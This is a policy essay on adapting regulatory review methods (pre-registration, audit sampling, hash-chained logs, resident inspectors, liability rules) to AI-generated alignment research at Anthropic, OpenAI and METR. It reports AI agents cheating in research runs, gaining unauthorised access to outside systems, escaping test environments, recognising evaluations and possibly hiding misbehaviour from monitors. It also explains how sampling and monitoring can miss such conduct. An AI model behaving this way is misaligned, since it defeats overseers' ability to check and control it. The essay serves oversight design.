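A rule from drug, nuclear or audit regulation will work for AI-generated alignment research only if the conditions the rule depends on also exist there. For instance, FDA reviewers can use raw trial data because sponsors send it in standard formats and the agency employs statisticians to analyse it.

| Feature | What it depends on in its own field | Does it carry over? |
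|---|---|---|
| Raw data in place of summaries | Standard formats and enough staff to analyse the data | With changes: AI has to do most of the reading |
| Analysis plans fixed in advance | Trials too slow and expensive to run secretly first | With changes: an outsider has to hold the plan and the final test |
| The reviewer's own calculations | Access to the inputs, and a theory tested against experiments | As it is for small open models, not yet for the largest ones |
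| Approval conditions checked in use | A product that changes slowly and a regulator that can withdraw approval | With changes: approval has to lapse when the model changes |
| Inspectors on site | A right of access that the company can't withdraw | With changes: access needs a basis in law |
| Liability for false statements | A person who knew the statement was false, or a duty to be accurate | With changes: the duty to be accurate matters more |
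| Published inspection results | One standard that inspectors apply to every firm | Not yet |
| Outside committees | Experts who don't depend on the industry and can see the evidence | With changes: committees should judge the tests |
| Protected informants | An insider who knows what happened and an agency that will act | As it is, but it will catch less |

### Raw data and fixed plans

A reviewer who sees more than a summary can find mistakes that other readers can't. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, using a small staff survey as part of its evidence. METR, which received non-public material, found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative (METR, 2026).

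An accurate summary can also leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

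Preparing records for an outsider can reveal problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering records for METR then came across transcripts the search had missed, and found a fourth incident. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

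Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would take a person more than 75 working years. Raw data are therefore useful only if AI does most of the reading. The reviewer's model should preferably come from a different company than the model that did the research, although models from different companies may still share some blind spots.

Analysis plans need a different change. An AI developer can run an experiment in secret, look at the result and then write the plan, which a drug company can't easily do with a pivotal trial. Each method in Anthropic's August project needed only about half an hour of training. Locking each plan in advance, as Anthropic did, doesn't stop useless methods from passing by chance if agents can keep trying new ones. If 150 useless methods each have a 2.5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%.

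An outside reviewer could hold the plan along with a final test that neither the developer nor its agents have seen. The developer would choose one method and take the test once. If the developer could keep retaking the test, its agents would start to fit their methods to it.

### What a random check misses

Auditors often check 59 items because a sample of that size will usually include at least one error if 5% of the items have errors. In Anthropic's August project, a monitor flagged 2.4% of the research runs for cheating. At that rate, a random sample of 59 runs would include no cheating about 24% of the time (0.976⁵⁹). A reviewer would need to check 124 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the cheating, a check of 59 runs will miss all of it about 49% of the time.

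Auditors examine all the largest items in an account and sample the rest. A similar approach would be better for AI research than choosing every run at random. A reviewer could examine every run behind the winning method, then use a random sample of the other runs to estimate how often agents cheat in them.

But if all the runs are genuine and the company picks which ones to submit, as Chubu did with its earthquake simulations at Hamaoka, neither check will reveal the selection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations and a safety test covers 200 of them. On average, the model will misbehave 20 times per run. A company that runs the test 30 times and publishes the best result will report about 12, or 6%. A reviewer who reads all 200 transcripts from that run will find no errors, because the result is real. A complete log would show the other 29 results, which would average close to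 20.

Chubu was able to rewrite its data after the regulator began asking questions. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry, and each new entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, unless it had been sending the latest hash to an outsider every hour.

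The company could still leave a run out of the log from the start. Auditors have a similar problem with unpaid bills that a company leaves out of its accounts, and they look for them in other records, such as later payments. A reviewer could compare the log with how long the computer chips were in use. If 1,601 logged runs of half an hour account for about 800 hours of work, and the chips were busy for 1,200 hours, the company has to explain the other 400. This check is strongest if the company rents its chips, because the cloud provider then has its own usage records.

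The agents might also tamper with the log. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He recommends treating whatever an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record it as critical to security. This may become harder, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests suggesting that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

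### Repeating the experiment

For small, openly available models, a reviewer can repeat a company's experiments much as the NRC repeats a licensee's calculations, and often more cheaply. Repeating experiments on a company's newest model requires access to that model. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In the NRC's terms, that is a review of the licensee's calculation rather than a confirmatory analysis.

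More time with the model would not make up for the lack of a tested theory that connects results on small models to results on large ones.

A repeated test may also give the same wrong answer if the model recognises it both times. Anthropic looked for signs of such recognition inside Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

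If the model misbehaved in 1% of all the transcripts, and never when it recognised a test, the rate in the remaining transcripts would be about 1.8%. That would be a modest correction if the two groups were otherwise alike. But the model may most easily recognise the tests with the most tempting opportunities to misbehave, in which case the true risk could be much higher. A reviewer with access to the model's internals could try suppressing the signals linked to recognising tests and see whether the model behaves worse.

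### Conditions that expire

The NRC set conditions on the use of the computer code at Maine Yankee, but for more than six years it did not learn that the plant was violating them. A condition on an alignment method might limit its use to models no larger than those in the experiments, which in the August project would have meant a limit of 14 billion parameters.

AI developers change their models far more often than nuclear licensees rebuild reactors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Software could continuously check some conditions on a method's use, and might detect within minutes that a developer had applied the method to a model above the size limit. People would still need to investigate other conditions, such as "the model does not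 recognise the test". No regulator currently approves alignment methods, so at first these conditions would bind a company only if it had agreed to them in a contract or its own policy.

### Inspectors inside an AI company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check both the finished models and how companies train them, and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

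On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six people from METR almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company computers and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An auditor with ties as close as some Gyges describes would probably have to step aside.

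Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. The law requires a reactor licensee to admit the NRC's resident inspectors, and the NRC rotates them to keep them independent. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, so unlike a company auditor, METR had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. An AI company could immediately give outside evaluators the access that resident inspectors have, but only a law can stop the company from withdrawing it.

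### When nobody lied

Ranbaxy's managers knew that the company's data were false. If AI agents reach a wrong conclusion and the staff who submit it believe it, nobody has lied, so a law against deliberate falsehood won't apply. The NRC's accuracy rule fits this case better because it also covers honest mistakes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is a partial precedent. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A court might therefore have to decide whether it was reasonable for a developer to trust AI-generated research that no person had checked.

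Executives could also certify particular facts, as the heads of public companies do under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. For example, they could certify that the log is complete and that they have disclosed every known case of cheating, since they can check both. Certifying that a model is aligned would achieve less, because they could sign in good faith and still be wrong.

Laws that protect informants need little adaptation. The California act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect staff who answer an outside evaluator's questions, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals makes this gap more important. Legislators could close it by counting evaluators with a formal role among the authorities.

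Informants will probably expose less, though. Ranbaxy employees could describe the fabrication because they had seen it or done it. If agents carry out thousands of experiments, perhaps no employee will have seen the bad one. Another AI system can look for problems, but it needs to be independent of the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Claude may notice a weak argument, but it may also share any blind spots of the models being assessed.

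### Publication and outside committees

The PCAOB's deficiency rates let readers compare audit firms because its inspectors apply the same standards to all of them. The closest equivalent for AI companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the field has no agreed definition of a deficiency, so comparing AI companies' deficiency rates would mean little at the moment.

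Companies also have reasons to withhold the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers could not test METR's judgement for themselves.

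Publishing a weakness could also help a future AI system exploit it. Anthropic omitted some specific weaknesses in its monitoring from its public August report to keep them out of AI training data, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog. Inspectors could send the details to a regulator and publish only how many serious weaknesses they found and how long the company took to fix them.

An outside committee that met for a day to vote on one company's model would have the same weakness as many FDA committees, because its members would depend on summaries. George Tidmarsh's suggestion that FDA committees should settle endpoints for a whole class of drugs may suit AI better. For example, a standing committee could decide whether a benchmark for deception measures the behaviour people are worried about. AI agents can't settle that question by running more experiments on the same benchmark,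 and a good answer would be useful to every company. Members may be hard to find, because many of the people who know the newest models well work, or used to work, for the companies that make them.

### METR's October review

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

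Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

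They had read the internal version, and examples in it that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report does disclose some gaps. According to ai.rud.is, an AI monitor checks roughly half of the text that passes through Anthropic's agent software, and researchers review about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system earlier in 2026 found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

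The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and didn't have the access that METR's embedded team has since received. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the February argument about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of later evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low and also thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

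An FDA reviewer who believed a drug probably worked but found the sponsor's evidence inadequate would have to recommend against approval. METR had no such decision to make, because Anthropic didn't need to prove its case to anyone before using its models. This difference in the burden of proof matters more than most of the individual features. The reviewers' main reason for accepting Anthropic's conclusion in October will stop applying as the models become more capable.

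### OpenAI's safety cases

Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and British nuclear operators have long had to write them. In September 2026 OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new and complicated behaviour.

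OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards OpenAI has introduced. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to find ways out of the test environment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

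Some of these claims would be easy to inspect. For example, a reviewer could order a halt without warning and time it. It would be harder to judge whether the strongest models had really tried to escape, since a model that wanted to get out later might avoid revealing a weakness. OpenAI also doesn't need an outside regulator to accept a safety case before it continues. Writing one will probably make staff think more carefully about what could go wrong, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a nuclear safety case that a regulator can reject.

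### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a company for negligently giving it incorrect or incomplete information, without having to prove that anyone lied.

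Unlike the FDA, the Commission doesn't have to approve a product before a company releases it, so the Commission usually has to find a problem and then act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

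Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, much alignment research could also fall outside the Commission's reach, because companies do it on models they haven't released. OpenAI's framework for complying with the EU and California laws covers the models it has released to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

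### Proposals for stronger review

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information, and they propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for advanced AI in general, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at the second level would see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

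Even the fourth level might not be enough for AI-generated research, because an honest company could pass on a false result that its AI agents had produced. The auditor would have to consider deception by the AI as well as by the people who run it, and errors that involve no deception.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, limits on moving between audit and industry jobs, and urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company. The Gujarat experiment supports the last recommendation, since auditors there reported more honestly when they were assigned at random and paid from a central fund. OpenAI has backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors, but standards alone would still let the company choose its auditor.

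The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* in 2024. The report emphasises that the FDA makes companies produce information that might not otherwise exist, and that the agency has the most leverage before a product goes on sale. METR's experience supports this. METR could point out weaknesses in Anthropic's survey and recommend a larger one, but it couldn't delay a model's release until Anthropic had done the work.

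Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They identify several ways approval regulation fits advanced AI badly. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer can keep changing a model and the software around it, so it is hard to define what the regulator has approved. Nobody understands some of the possible harms well enough to put probabilities on them. Risks may also spread from one system to others, and several companies may share responsibility for a product. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods before relying on approval.

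The objection that products keep changing is weaker for a single piece of research. A reviewer can freeze one version of the model, code and data, and check whether the experiment supports the claim. But the objection still applies when the company uses the result for its next model.

Standards for reporting and repeating tests would help with the part of the evidence that can be frozen. *STREAM* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI companies should disclose about tests for dangerous biological and chemical abilities, so that outsiders can judge the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' own procedures to be reproducible where feasible. A developer would also have to keep the exact version of the model it tested, or no outsider could repeat an experiment like the one Anthropic ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

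### Too slow, or falsely reassuring

METR published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on November 9. The FDA usually takes ten months to review a standard drug application. On that schedule, a company could release several new models before the regulator finished reviewing the first. Reviewers would either delay a great deal of useful work or approve models that had already fallen out of use.

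Much of the delay in drug and reactor reviews comes from work that AI research doesn't need, such as running another trial or building a test facility. A reviewer can repeat many small AI experiments within days. Reviewers could also follow a developer's methods from one model to the next, as the NRC's advisory committee followed NuScale's design, and concentrate on what changed. They would still need time to judge whether the experiments supported the conclusion, and they might need more as the research became harder to understand.

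The risk of false comfort is harder to remove. At Indian Point, another agency trusted a poor calculation because the NRC had made it. The banks' risk models underestimated defaults even though German supervisors had approved them. If an official reviewer confirms that a company's log is complete and its experiments are repeatable, many readers will conclude that the model is safe, even though all the experiments may depend on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

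A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing what it has not checked alongside what it has. Assurance levels are meant to do this, since readers who see that an audit is first-level should know that the auditor relied heavily on the company. But few people outside the field will know what the level means, and a company can advertise it as a pass.
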